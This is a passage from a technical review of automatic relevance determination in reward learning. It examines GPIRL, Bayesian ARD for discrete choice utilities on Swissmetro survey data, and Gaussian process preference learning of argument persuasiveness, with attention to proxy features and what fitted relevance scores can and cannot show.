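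This objective resembles the evidence but lacks its main property, an automatic penalty on complexity. Cai explains that this penalty comes from averaging over functions and disappears if one maximises over the function and the lengthscales together, as GPIRL does. Cai warns of overfitting, but GPIRL keeps the prior density in its objective, so it typically fails by switching off every feature.

The linear example from the previous section shows why. For one feature with estimate $\hat w$ and standard error $s$, maximising jointly over the weight $w$ and its prior variance $v$ means maximising

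$$-\frac{(\hat w - w)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}\log v - \frac{w^2}{2v}$$

When $w = 0$, the expression grows without limit as $v$ shrinks. This happens even for correctness, whose estimate was 16 standard errors from zero. The only sensible answer is a local peak, which exists only when the estimate is more than two standard errors from zero, whereas ARD's threshold is one. For length, the local peak is at a weight of 0.187, almost exactly ARD's answer.

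In GPIRL, as the weights in $\Lambda$ approach zero, the inducing points become indistinguishable under the kernel. The determinant of $K_{uu}$ then goes to zero, and the objective rises without limit as long as the rewards shrink too. Levine and colleagues explain in a poster that ordinary Gaussian process regression avoids this because its outputs are fixed and noisy. GPIRL needs two safeguards. It models the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, which prevents any two from becoming perfectly correlated while at least one feature has a positive weight. It also subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(K_{uu}^{-2})$, which grows much faster than the log-determinant as the kernel degenerates. This term favours kernels that keep the inducing points distinct, so it works against pruning.

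The penalty $\sum_i \log(\Lambda_{ii} + 1)$ favours pruning. Its slope is 1 at a weight of zero and 0.1 at a weight of 9, so it pushes small weights towards zero much more strongly than large ones. A weight at zero stays there unless raising it improves the rest of the objective by more than 1 per unit. Levine and colleagues chose this penalty because it gave the best results. Any sparsity in GPIRL's weights therefore comes partly from a penalty added by hand, which ordinary ARD doesn't need.

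The search returns a single best value for each weight, with no indication of how uncertain it is. Levine and colleagues also used a deterministic approximation, which sets the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the reward to zero away from the inducing points and so removes an integral they could not compute. A state unlike any inducing point then gets a reward near zero, the prior mean, with no uncertainty attached. They suggested that a later version could keep this uncertainty and use it to avoid unfamiliar states or request more demonstrations. The objective has several local peaks, so they restarted the search from a few random points.

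### Coloured objects on a grid

One test environment was a grid of 32 by 32 cells with randomly scattered objects, each with an outer and an inner colour. The agent could step in any of four directions or stay put, and 30% of the time it moved in a random direction instead. A cell had a positive reward if it was within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2. It had a negative reward if it was near outer colour 1 only, and no reward otherwise. The features were the distances to the nearest object of each outer and each inner colour. Levine and colleagues varied the number of colours from 2 to 12, so there were between 4 and 24 distances, of which only two mattered. In another version, they replaced each distance with 32 yes-or-no features, one per cutoff, giving up to 768 in total.

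They scored a learned reward by how much true reward an agent loses by acting on it. They repeated each test eight times with different random grids and also scored each learned reward on four new grids, with the same number of colours but new object positions. (The poster gives ten new grids.)

With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, acting on GPIRL's reward was as good as acting on the true one. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL stayed accurate as the number of colours rose to 12. Maximum-entropy methods with a linear reward did worse, even with a prior that favours sparse weights. FIRL, an earlier method by the same team, also did worse. It can learn nonlinear rewards but assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

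### Speed near police

The second environment was a simulated three-lane highway on which the agent could drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The true rule was to drive as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The features were the agent's speed and lane, and its distances to the nearest car, motorcycle, civilian vehicle and police vehicle, ahead and behind.

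A linear reward can't express this rule. It can favour speed and penalise being near police, but the penalty is the same at any speed. A Gaussian process can represent the combination, but its relevance weights would show only that speed and distance to police matter, not that the effect of one depends on the other.

With yes-or-no features, GPIRL did only slightly better than the other methods on the highways used for training, but much better on new ones. Levine and colleagues concluded that the other methods had learned passable rewards expressed in the wrong features. GPIRL also learned the rule about as well from human drivers as from simulated demonstrations.

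The main text shows maps of learned rewards but does not list the fitted weights for any colour or vehicle type. The claim that GPIRL found the relevant features therefore rests on how well its rewards transferred. For the distance features, the weights alone would not have shown which ones the reward used, because GPIRL first passed each distance through an S-shaped function whose centre and steepness it also learned. If the centre is far outside the range of the data, the function is nearly flat across the data, and the feature has little effect whatever its weight.

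### Why new environments are a better test

Suppose a green object stands next to every rewarding spot on one grid. A reward for being near green would then produce the same paths as the true reward, and no score computed on that grid could distinguish the two. If the green objects are elsewhere on a new grid, an agent that seeks them out loses reward. Moving the objects is therefore a rough test of whether a learned reward relies on nearness to green, because that irrelevant feature no longer coincides with the true reward.

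Behaviour in one fixed environment isn't enough to identify the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows theoretically that a learner that can choose how actions lead to new states can recover, from a few experiments, as much of the reward as is possible in principle. Amin and Singh's learner uses behaviour from every environment it chooses, whereas Levine and colleagues learned from one environment and used their others only for scoring.

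A transfer score measures the reward as a whole rather than any single feature. If GPIRL gave an irrelevant colour a weight too small to change the best path, the agent would lose nothing, and the score would not reveal the mistake. Testing in a few new environments may also miss a serious mistake. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the reward recovered from demonstrations in two environments is the exact negative of the true one and performs very badly in a third.

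Conversely, a reward can transfer badly even if it uses the right features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) tested GPIRL on a grid where every cell is red or blue. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine cells in a neighbourhood are blue, −1 if five are, and 0 otherwise. The features are the colours of those nine cells, so all of them matter. GPIRL did well on the training grid but much worse than Jin and colleagues' method on new grids. This is probably because its smooth kernel leads it to predict similar rewards for similar neighbourhoods, whereas here changing one cell can turn +1 into −1.

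The 2011 experiments also do not show how much ARD contributed. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and the main text does not compare GPIRL with the same Gaussian process using one shared lengthscale. Some of GPIRL's advantage on new grids and highways must come from its ability to represent nonlinear rewards, and it is unclear how much comes from the feature weights.

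### Random distractors and real proxies

Most of the irrelevant colours were easy for GPIRL to rule out. An object placed at random is near rewarding cells only by chance, and such correlations weaken with more demonstrations. The inner colours are a partial exception because they belong to the same objects as the outer ones. With two colours assigned evenly, half of the objects with outer colour 1 also have inner colour 1, so the distance to one colour is related to the distance to the other on every grid. With twelve colours, the proportion falls to a twelfth. Adding colours therefore increased the number of distractors but made the inner colours less misleading.

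Proxy features are more stubborn. If longer answers tend to be more thorough in one set of comparisons, they probably will be in the next set too, and a reward model that relies on length will pass a test on new data of the same kind. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated the problem with neural reward models trained on about 52,000 comparisons of simulated robot behaviour:

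| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples had the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of getting it close to the mouth, so the robot scored higher by moving it past the mouth and behind the head. Unseen comparisons from the same source could not reveal this error because they rarely showed a spoon behind the head.

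Distinguishing a proxy from the feature it stands in for requires data in which the two vary separately. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tried to teach a robot arm to avoid a laptop that stood next to a harmless cup. When they gave corrections by moving the arm, none of the four models learned that the laptop was the reason, and all of them heavily penalized the area around both objects. They then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop. One model now learned something close to the true penalty, two penalized too wide an area, and one still failed to connect the penalty with the laptop. They generated all the corrections themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would provide such clean ones.

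### What later methods kept

Jin and colleagues kept the coloured grids, the highway and the deterministic approximation, but replaced the separate feature weights with a second layer of Gaussian processes that learns its own features. Their rewards transferred better than GPIRL's on both the coloured grids and the red and blue ones. But the learned features have no names, so the model no longer has one relevance score per input. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık (2020) kept the Gaussian process but learned from comparisons between two robot trajectories, since people find it hard to demonstrate tasks on robots with many joints.

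Bajgar and colleagues approximate a full posterior over rewards instead of looking for a single best one. In 100 small gridworlds, their 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, against 52% for an earlier approximation. For a highway task, they use an ARD kernel in the prior. Its inputs are 25 numbers describing the positions and speeds of five vehicles, plus the choice among five actions. They use the kernel to obtain good rewards rather than to find out which inputs matter, and they do not report the lengthscales, which are learned along with the rest of the model.

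Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, directly compare learned and true weights, which the 2011 paper does not do. They use a smaller coloured grid, a linear reward with 16 features and an ordinary normal prior without ARD. They report that the two relevant features were recovered accurately and the other 14 received weights near zero, but their own error measure contradicts this. The true and recovered weight vectors, scaled to length 1, were on average 1.36 apart, and two unrelated (perpendicular) vectors would be 1.41 apart. Their default grid also contained no blue objects, although one of the two simulated experts was supposed to seek them out. No demonstration on that grid could reveal the weight on blue, so any value the method returned for it came from the prior.

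## Utility functions inferred from travel choices

In *Bayesian Automatic Relevance Determination for Utility Function Specification in Discrete Choice Models*, a study of train and car travel, Rodrigues, Ortelli and colleagues (2019) simulated choices from known utility functions, applied ARD and listed the fitted relevance scores. Readers can therefore compare the scores with the true utility functions, which they can't do with the published GPIRL results.

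### A reward model for journeys

Transport researchers use discrete choice models to predict how people will travel. Such a model gives each option a utility and assumes that people choose the option with the highest one. Researchers can observe only part of the utility, $V$, and treat the rest as random. As *mlogit*, a guide to software for these models, explains, independent random parts with a Gumbel distribution lead to the multinomial logit model. In this model, person $n$ chooses option $i$ with probability

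$$P_n(i) = \frac{e^{V_{in}}}{\sum_j e^{V_{jn}}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the utility is a reward model for journeys, learned from people's choices. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) points out that researchers in the field want to infer how people decide as well as forecast what they will do, so it matters which terms $V$ contains.

The data came from a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground railway, given to passengers on trains between St. Gallen and Geneva. Respondents chose between an ordinary train, Swissmetro and a car, if they owned one. Ortelli (2019), in *Automatic Utility Specification in DCMs*, classes these answers as stated preferences, meaning that people said what they would choose but did not make the journey. Rodrigues and colleagues used 10,692 answers from 1,188 people, nine per person.

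The basic variables were travel time, cost, headway (the interval between departures) and a constant for each option's baseline appeal. The candidates also included logarithms of these variables and interactions with the purpose of the trip, the traveller's age and whether the traveller had an annual season ticket. This gave 252 coefficients, which can form about $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ different utilities with exactly ten coefficients. A larger list of 602 added interactions with income, luggage and who paid for the trip, and further transformations, including the Box-Cox transformation, a family of curves that includes the logarithm and the straight line.

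### One variance for each group of coefficients

The prior for each coefficient is

$$\beta_{kdi} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda_{di})$$

where $i$ is the option, $d$ the term and $k$ the category within the term. The variance $\lambda_{di}$, one over the precision, is the relevance score. An interaction between cost and trip purpose needs eight coefficients, one for each of the nine purposes except the baseline. They share one variance, so ARD keeps all eight or none. Rodrigues and colleagues put no hyperprior on the variances, because it would have added more parameters for the modeller to set.

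When coefficients share a variance, the threshold of one standard error applies to the group as a whole. If the columns are independent and the standard errors equal, ARD keeps a group when its average squared estimate exceeds the squared standard error. A single irrelevant coefficient passes this test by chance 32% of the time, and an irrelevant group of eight passes 43% of the time. The 252 coefficients form 72 groups, so if the utility has about ten true terms, 20 or more irrelevant groups should have scores above zero, most of them tiny.

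### The algorithm

The evidence has no closed form here, so Rodrigues and colleagues use mean-field variational inference. They give each coefficient a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $c$, and choose these values to maximise a lower bound on the log evidence. For a group of $K$ coefficients, the best variance is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k^2 + c_k^2)$$

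In the earlier linear example, length had a posterior mean of 0.1875 and a posterior variance of about 0.0023. The formula gives a prior variance of 0.0375, the same as before. Substituting the formula into the bound eliminates $\lambda$, so the algorithm fits only $\mu$ and $c$.

The fitting method, doubly stochastic variational inference, comes from Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla (2014), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Bayes for non-Conjugate Inference*. Each round has four steps:

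1. Draw a standard normal number $z$ for each coefficient and set $\beta = \mu + cz$.
2. Draw a small batch of choices and calculate how their log probability changes with each $\beta$. This slope is a sum over the batch. Each choice contributes the value of the variable times the gap between the outcome (1 if the person chose that option, 0 if not) and the model's probability for it. Scale the sum up to the full dataset.
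3. Move $\mu$ in the direction of the slope minus $K\mu / \sum_k (c_k^2 + \mu_k^2)$, which pulls it towards zero.
4. Move $c$ in the direction of the slope times $z$, plus $1/c - Kc / \sum_k (c_k^2 + \mu_k^2)$.

The name refers to the two random draws, one of coefficients and one of data. The pull in step 3 makes the result sparse. For a coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.05, the pull is about 1.2 if the mean is 0.8 and about 8.8 if the mean is 0.03.

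Once the values stop changing, the modeller computes each $\lambda$ and keeps the terms whose scores are well above zero. The search may stop at a local maximum, and the independence assumption can affect which of several correlated terms are kept. On a laptop, a run took about ten minutes with 252 coefficients and nearly an hour with 602.

### Choices from a known utility

To create the test data, Rodrigues and colleagues wrote nine utility functions, fitted the coefficients of each to the real answers, and then replaced those answers with new ones drawn from the fitted probabilities. They call the data semi-artificial because the journeys and travellers are real. The candidate terms are therefore correlated in realistic ways, which makes this a harder test than one with randomly generated inputs.

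Counting each interaction as one term, the nine utilities contain 93 true terms, and ARD clearly recovered 89 of them. It missed the other four in different ways:

- It gave the cost of driving a score of zero in a utility that also included an interaction between that cost and trip purpose. Rodrigues and colleagues think that the interaction absorbed the effect.
- It gave the headway of Swissmetro a score of 0.001, below the 0.002 of a cost term that was not in the true utility.
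- It chose the logarithm of train travel time over the Box-Cox version. The two columns had a correlation of 0.998.
- It missed an interaction between the cost of driving and luggage, and Rodrigues and colleagues found no obvious explanation.

The fitted effect of luggage may have been close to zero. The true coefficients came from real answers, so a term can be part of the true utility and still hardly affect anyone's choice.

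Apart from that logarithm, no false term scored above 0.002. At least eleven scored 0.001 or 0.002 across the twelve runs, and the tables would show any score below 0.0005 as 0.000. For example, with a standard error of 0.02, an irrelevant coefficient estimated at 1.2 standard errors from zero would stay in the model with a score of about 0.0002. So these results don't contradict the lenient threshold.

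The lowest score among the 89 recovered terms was 0.003, so a cutoff between 0.002 and 0.003 would have separated them from the false ones. An analyst with real data could not know where to put this cutoff.

Rodrigues and colleagues tested three utilities with both lists, and ARD found the same terms with the longer list of 602 as with the shorter one. For one of these utilities, they also added columns of random noise for a total of 3,000 candidates, and ARD still recovered every term. However, random noise is an easy distractor to reject, like the randomly placed objects in the GPIRL experiments.

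The published tests vary neither the number of choices nor the amount of noise. With a tenth as many choices, standard errors would be about 3.2 times as large. By the linear theory, a term that is now three standard errors from zero would then be only 0.95 standard errors from zero on average, and ARD would prune it about half the time. The tests did use noisy choices, since even the true utilities predicted only 62% to 66% of unseen ones. *Fully Data-driven but Interpretable Human Behavioural Modelling with Differentiable Discrete Choice Model* (2024) also recovers known utilities, using a different method, but its test with nonlinear utilities was much easier because the data were clean enough for the true model to predict 97.5% of choices.

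In a later test on semi-artificial Swissmetro data, whether a weak term was kept depended heavily on how strict the method was. *A Grammar-Based Framework for Utility Function Specification* (Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo, 2025) searched for utilities with an evolutionary algorithm that subtracts a penalty $\alpha$ from the log-likelihood for each parameter. The true utility included headway. All of the best models kept it at penalties of 0 to 2, but only 37% did at penalties of 3 to 7, and 7% at 8 to 10. To justify a penalty of $\alpha$, a single coefficient must be about $\sqrt{2\alpha}$ standard errors from zero, so the strictest settings required four or more. At the lenient settings, 20% of the models included luggage, which was not in the true utility.

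### Why accuracy would not have caught the mistakes

*Functional effects models* (2025), which adds machine learning to choice models, calls a synthetic experiment the only true way to assess the behavioural quality of such models. The results of Rodrigues and colleagues illustrate why. In the utility where ARD ranked a false cost term above the true headway term, it predicted 62.3% of unseen choices correctly, the same share as a model with the true terms, and its log-likelihood on those choices was only 2.7 lower. An analyst who saw only these numbers would have had no reason to doubt the ranking.

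In the last of the nine utilities, by contrast, ARD recovered all twelve terms, but its log-likelihood on unseen choices was 66 lower than that of the model with the true terms. In another utility, ARD was slightly more accurate than the model with the true terms, at 63.8% against 63.6%. Knowing the true utility lets researchers check each relevance score separately, whereas accuracy measures all the terms together and depends little on a weak or replaceable one.

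### The real answers

With the real answers, ARD kept many more terms. The twenty highest-scoring coefficients for the train belonged to twelve terms, and eight of those were versions of cost: cost itself, its logarithm, and the interactions of each with trip purpose, age and season ticket. Perhaps ARD combined several versions because no single one had the right shape.

Ortelli, Hillel and colleagues (2021), in *Assisted specification of discrete choice models*, argue that real data have no single best model, though synthetic data may. They propose a search that returns a set of good models for the analyst to compare. Rodrigues and colleagues instead built seven specifications, R1 to R7, adding terms roughly in order of their scores. They then refitted the coefficients by maximum likelihood and compared the two largest specifications with two written by people, one from the original 2001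 analysis and one from the example for the PyLogit software package.

| Specification | Coefficients | BIC | Log-likelihood on unseen choices | Accuracy on unseen choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 9 | 17,050 | −2,535 | 64.4% |
| PyLogit example | 14 | 16,252 | −2,450 | 65.0% |
| R6 | 27 | 15,542 | −2,421 | 67.7% |
| R7 | 34 | 15,549 | −2,430 | 67.9% |

BIC measures fit with a penalty for extra coefficients, and lower is better. R6 and R7 beat both human specifications on every measure, though an expert could do better than a package's example. Rodrigues and colleagues also seem to have selected the terms using all the answers before setting some aside for testing, which would favour R6 and R7.

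These specifications also needed human judgment. Rodrigues and colleagues merged the nine trip purposes into three, and when ARD kept both a variable and its logarithm, they used the one with the higher score. The two scores are comparable only if the variable and its logarithm have the same spread.

R6 also contains an obvious error in how cost affects shopping trips. For train journeys, the coefficient on the logarithm of cost is −2.64, but an interaction adds 3.28 for shopping trips. The sum is positive, so in the model a higher fare makes the train more attractive to shoppers, before any adjustment for age or season ticket. The same happens for Swissmetro. Both interactions had high relevance scores (2.5 and 2.3) and p-values below 0.001. The fitted model relies on them, but it is implausible that shoppers prefer higher fares.

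### True terms missing from the list

Rodrigues and colleagues suspect that the error arose from a three-way interaction between cost, purpose and season ticket. ARD could not select such an interaction because the candidates included only interactions between two variables. The semi-artificial tests could not reveal this weakness because every true term was always among the candidates. A simple extension would have been to remove a true term from the candidates and record which others gained relevance.

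The tests also drew each choice independently, using the same multinomial logit model that ARD then fitted. Real respondents answered nine questions each, and someone who dislikes driving probably dislikes it in all nine. Treating these answers as independent overstates how much information they contain, which makes the standard errors too small and leads ARD to keep more irrelevant terms. *Functional effects models* tested a standard model on data that violated its assumption that differences between people are normally distributed, and the model failed to recover the true distribution.

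The simulated choices also depended only on variables in the data. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* that a variable can be strongly associated with choices because both have an unmeasured common cause. Season tickets are a likely example, since people who enjoy trains are probably more likely to buy one. For the real answers, the interaction between season ticket and train travel time had the highest score, 9.5, which may partly reflect a liking for trains that the survey did not measure.

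### How choice modellers took it up

Rodrigues, Ortelli and Bierlaire (2022) published a journal version under the same title and renamed the method MNL-ARD. The new abstract describes recovery as accurate instead of "very" accurate. The *DCM ARD* code is public, but no independent group seems to have repeated the recovery tests.

Each score is a single fitted number that reflects the size of a coefficient, so a true term with a small effect gets a low score however certain the effect is. For example, the logarithm of Swissmetro's headway scored 0.003. Others in the field have sometimes read more into the scores than this. *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (2021), a discussion paper, describes them as posterior distributions and says that high values indicate that a term is likely to be in the optimal utility.

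Later research on choosing utilities automatically has mostly used other methods. *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (2026) lists neighbourhood search, grammars and reinforcement learning among them. In *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025) asked twelve versions of seven language models to propose utilities, then judged the proposals on fit, complexity and whether the coefficients had plausible signs. Haj Yahia and colleagues reject any model in which a higher cost or longer travel time raises utility. Either sign check would have flagged the shopping error in R6, but not ARD's ranking of a false cost term above headway.

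## Persuasiveness scores learned from pairwise judgments of arguments

Simpson and Gurevych (2018) applied ARD to text in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*. They described short written arguments with about 32,300 features, trained a Gaussian process on people's judgments of which of two arguments was more convincing, and learned a separate lengthscale for each feature. The trained Gaussian process is a reward model for persuasiveness, fitted to the same kind of data as a chatbot's reward model.

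### Where the comparisons came from

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, took 1,052 arguments of 10 to 110 words from 16 debates on two debate websites. One debate was whether physical education should be mandatory in schools. Each side of a debate counts as a separate topic, for a total of 32. Crowd workers compared only arguments for the same side, so that their own opinions would matter less. Five workers judged each of 16,927 pairs and wrote a short reason for each choice.

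Habernal and Gurevych then dropped the least reliable 5% of the pairs, the ties, and the pairs that created a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That left 11,650 pairs (Simpson and Gurevych count 11,642), which researchers still use, for example in *Persuasion Index* (2026). With the cycles gone, the arguments in each topic can be ranked in an order that agrees with every remaining label. This suits a reward model, which gives each argument a single score and so cannot represent cycles like those in the raw judgments.

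Simpson and Gurevych trained a model on 31 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 32 topics. Each round is called a fold. The training data in each fold excludes the arguments used for testing but includes those for the opposite side of the same debate.

### Gaussian process preference learning

The method, which Chu and Ghahramani introduced in 2005, assumes that each argument has a score $f(x)$ that depends on its features $x$. When someone compares two arguments, independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs each score, and the person picks the argument with the higher result. The probability of preferring argument $a$ to argument $b$ is then

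$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(x_a) - f(x_b)}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is called a probit likelihood. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, set $\sigma^2$ to 0.5, which makes the denominator 1. A lead of one unit then gives an 84% chance of winning, against 73% under the Bradley-Terry model. The two curves have almost the same shape once the scores are rescaled. The advantage of the probit is that it makes it easy to allow for uncertainty about the scores:

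$$P(a \succ b \mid \text{data}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat f_a - \hat f_b}{\sqrt{1 + \operatorname{Var}(f_a - f_b)}}\right)$$

Here $\hat f_a$ and $\hat f_b$ are the posterior means, and the variance is the posterior variance of the difference between the two scores. If $\hat f_a - \hat f_b = 1$, the predicted chance is 84% when the variance is zero and 69% when it is 3.

The prior on $f$ is a Gaussian process with one lengthscale per feature. Combined with the probit likelihood, it gives a posterior with no closed form, so Simpson and Gurevych approximate it:

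1. They replace the likelihood of each label with a normal distribution of about the same variance.
2. They replace the curve $\Phi$ with its tangent at the current estimate of the scores. The posterior is then normal and easy to compute. The new scores give a new tangent, and the two steps alternate until they settle.
3. They describe the function by its values at 500 inducing points and work out all other scores from these. In the 2019 version, the points are the centres of clusters of similar arguments.

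Each update uses a random batch of pairs, so its cost does not grow with the dataset.

This posterior covers the scores but not the lengthscales. The method selects a single value for each lengthscale by maximising a lower bound on the log evidence, so the fitted values have no error bars. The gap between the bound and the log evidence also varies with the lengthscales, so the method can select a value partly because it makes the bound tighter.

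Most of the features are linguistic ones that Habernal and Gurevych had devised. They record the argument's words and word pairs, grammatical patterns, readability, spelling, punctuation and five grades of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The others are the coordinates of the argument's average word embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the meanings of its words.

### One point of accuracy for two hours of computing

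Simpson and Gurevych set the starting value of each feature's lengthscale with the median heuristic, which is based on the median difference in that feature between two arguments. With the lengthscales fixed at these values, training took about 10 minutes per fold and the model predicted 79% of the unseen judgments correctly. Optimising the lengthscales took about two hours per fold and raised accuracy to 80%, or roughly 116 more correct pairs out of 11,642.

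However, the probabilities got worse. The cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct answer, rose from 0.47 to 0.51. Always answering 50% would give 0.69. The optimised model was right slightly more often but must have been more confident in some of its mistakes. Overfitting is a likely reason. Each fold had 32,310 lengthscales to learn from about 11,300 training pairs, nearly three per pair. The evidence's automatic penalty on complexity gives much less protection when the method also selects tens of thousands of lengthscales.

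In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) provide a baseline for these numbers by always picking the argument with more tokens, a rule that needs no training. They also fine-tuned BERT, a neural language model.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picking the longer argument | 76% |
| Recurrent neural network (Habernal and Gurevych) | 76% |
| Support vector machine (Habernal and Gurevych) | 78% |
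| Gaussian process, heuristic lengthscales | 79% |
| Gaussian process, optimised lengthscales | 80% |
| Fine-tuned BERT (Toledo and colleagues) | 83% |

In a pilot study, the best-ranked worker on each pair agreed with the final label 93.5% of the time. The 80% figure is in some doubt because Toledo and colleagues could not reproduce it when they ran the code. They reported the problem to Simpson and Gurevych, but it was still unsolved when Toledo and colleagues published their paper.

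### Which of the features are proxies?

Simpson and Gurevych divided each fitted lengthscale by its starting value, which puts the features on a common scale. The search made the model more sensitive to features with a normalised lengthscale below 1 and less sensitive to those with one above 1.

| Feature | Normalised lengthscale | Weight in the squared distance, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
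| Positive sentiment | 0.636 | 2.5 |
| Share of words over six letters | 0.734 | 1.9 |
| Very positive sentiment | 3.001 | 0.11 |

The last column follows from the ARD kernel, in which a feature contributes to the squared distance between two inputs in proportion to $1/\ell^2$. A feature with a weight of 2.5 can still contribute little to that distance when there are thousands of other features. If two arguments differ in positive sentiment and 500 other features, each by one starting lengthscale, positive sentiment makes up about 0.5% of the squared distance between them.

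The share of long words is the clearest candidate proxy. Replacing "use" with "utilise" throughout an argument raises the share without improving the reasoning. But long words also tend to accompany specific content, such as the names of diseases in an argument about exercise, and this may be why they help predict the judgments.

Positive sentiment is harder to classify as a legitimate feature or a proxy. In the example that Habernal and Gurevych print, one worker rejected an argument because it was harsh and attacked people, so tone was part of what the workers found convincing. The lengthscale would be 0.636 whether a developer wants to predict persuasion, which makes tone a legitimate feature, or to reward sound reasoning, which makes it a proxy.

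A lengthscale also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the fitted model favours positive arguments, penalises them, or prefers moderate positivity. A short lengthscale may reflect a sharply bending relationship more than a large effect. When Habernal and Gurevych examined their own models' mistakes, they found some very negative arguments that the workers had considered weaker and others that they had considered stronger. To find the direction, someone would have to vary the sentiment score while holding the other features fixed and record how the output changes.

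The long lengthscale for very positive sentiment doesn't show that this sentiment has no effect on the model's predictions either. If the five sentiment scores add up to one, as class probabilities would, each can be calculated from the other four. The model could then still respond to very positive arguments without the "very positive" score.

Length is probably the most important proxy in this dataset, but it could easily fail to show up in a table of individual lengthscales. Thousands of words and word pairs have their own columns, and nearly all of these columns are zero for a short argument. Short arguments therefore resemble one another, and the Gaussian process can give them all low scores without any single column having a short lengthscale.

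Length also predicts well without any training. Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, ranked the arguments by length alone and got a rank correlation of 0.425 with the ranking derived from the workers' judgments, compared with 0.402 for the support vector machine with all its linguistic features. According to Potash and colleagues, the workers overwhelmingly cited more detail, more facts or better reasoning when they explained their choices in writing. Longer arguments usually have more room for these, so length is a proxy for qualities the workers said they valued.

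Toledo and colleagues collected new pairs in which the two arguments differed in length by at most 20%. Picking the longer argument was right only 55% of the time on these pairs. The Gaussian process with heuristic lengthscales, trained from scratch on them, was right 71% of the time, so the method can evidently learn cues other than length. Nobody seems to have tested the model trained on the original pairs on arguments of similar length, so how much that model relied on length is still unknown.

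### A search that stopped after 25 steps

To save time, Simpson and Gurevych limited the optimisation to 25 iterations, and every run reached the limit. All the normalised lengthscales began at 1, and most were still close to 1 at the end. Simpson and Gurevych acknowledge that a value near 1 may mean that the feature is only weakly relevant, or that there was too little data or too little time to learn its lengthscale.

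In a finished fit, an irrelevant input ends up with a very long lengthscale, like the 140 in Cai's two-input example. A feature whose lengthscale stays at 1 still contributes to the distance between arguments with its full starting weight, so changing it can change the score. Someone checking a reward model who read "near 1" as "ignored" would therefore be wrong about thousands of features.

The features that did move were not a fair sample. For the Gaussian ARD kernel, the effect of a small change in the logarithm of a lengthscale on the similarity of two arguments is

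$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial \log \ell_j} = k(x, x')\,\frac{(x_j - x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}$$

which is zero whenever the two arguments have the same value of feature $j$. A sentiment score or a share of long words differs in almost every pair. A word that occurs in only five of the roughly 1,019 training arguments differs in about 1% of pairs, so its lengthscale usually gets a much weaker push. After 25 steps, a rare word that strongly affects people's judgments could easily have moved less than a common feature with a slight effect.

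More iterations might not have solved the problem. Research on Bayesian optimisation, which uses Gaussian processes to search for the best settings for a system that is slow or expensive to test, has found that lengthscales can get stuck at their starting values. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that with many inputs and an unsuitable starting value, the gradient of the evidence nearly vanishes and the lengthscale does not change. A common default starting value is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With this lengthscale and 100 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, two typical points have a similarity of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The model therefore treats all points as unrelated, and a slightly longer lengthscale makes no visible difference.

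*Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) instead starts the search at $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. In the example, this raises the typical similarity to about 0.92, and in the paper's experiments the gradients no longer vanished. But *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) proves that the prediction error becomes less and less sensitive to a shared lengthscale as that lengthscale grows, and that this can make direct optimisation inefficient when there are many inputs.

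A hyperprior restarts the stalled search, but it can lead to a different false reading. In one demonstration in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, the model had a single observation, which gives almost no information about how quickly a function varies. The lengthscale still moved from its starting value to the peak of the hyperprior. An analyst who saw only the final value might think it was learned from the data.

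Restarting the search from different values is a simple way to check whether the data determine a feature's lengthscale. They probably do if the normalised lengthscale ends near 0.6 whether it starts at 0.3, 1 or 3. If it ends wherever it started, it is an artefact of the starting value. With 32,310 lengthscales and two hours per fold, three full sets of runs would take about eight days on one machine, which is practical for a single audit.

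### An average over the successful folds

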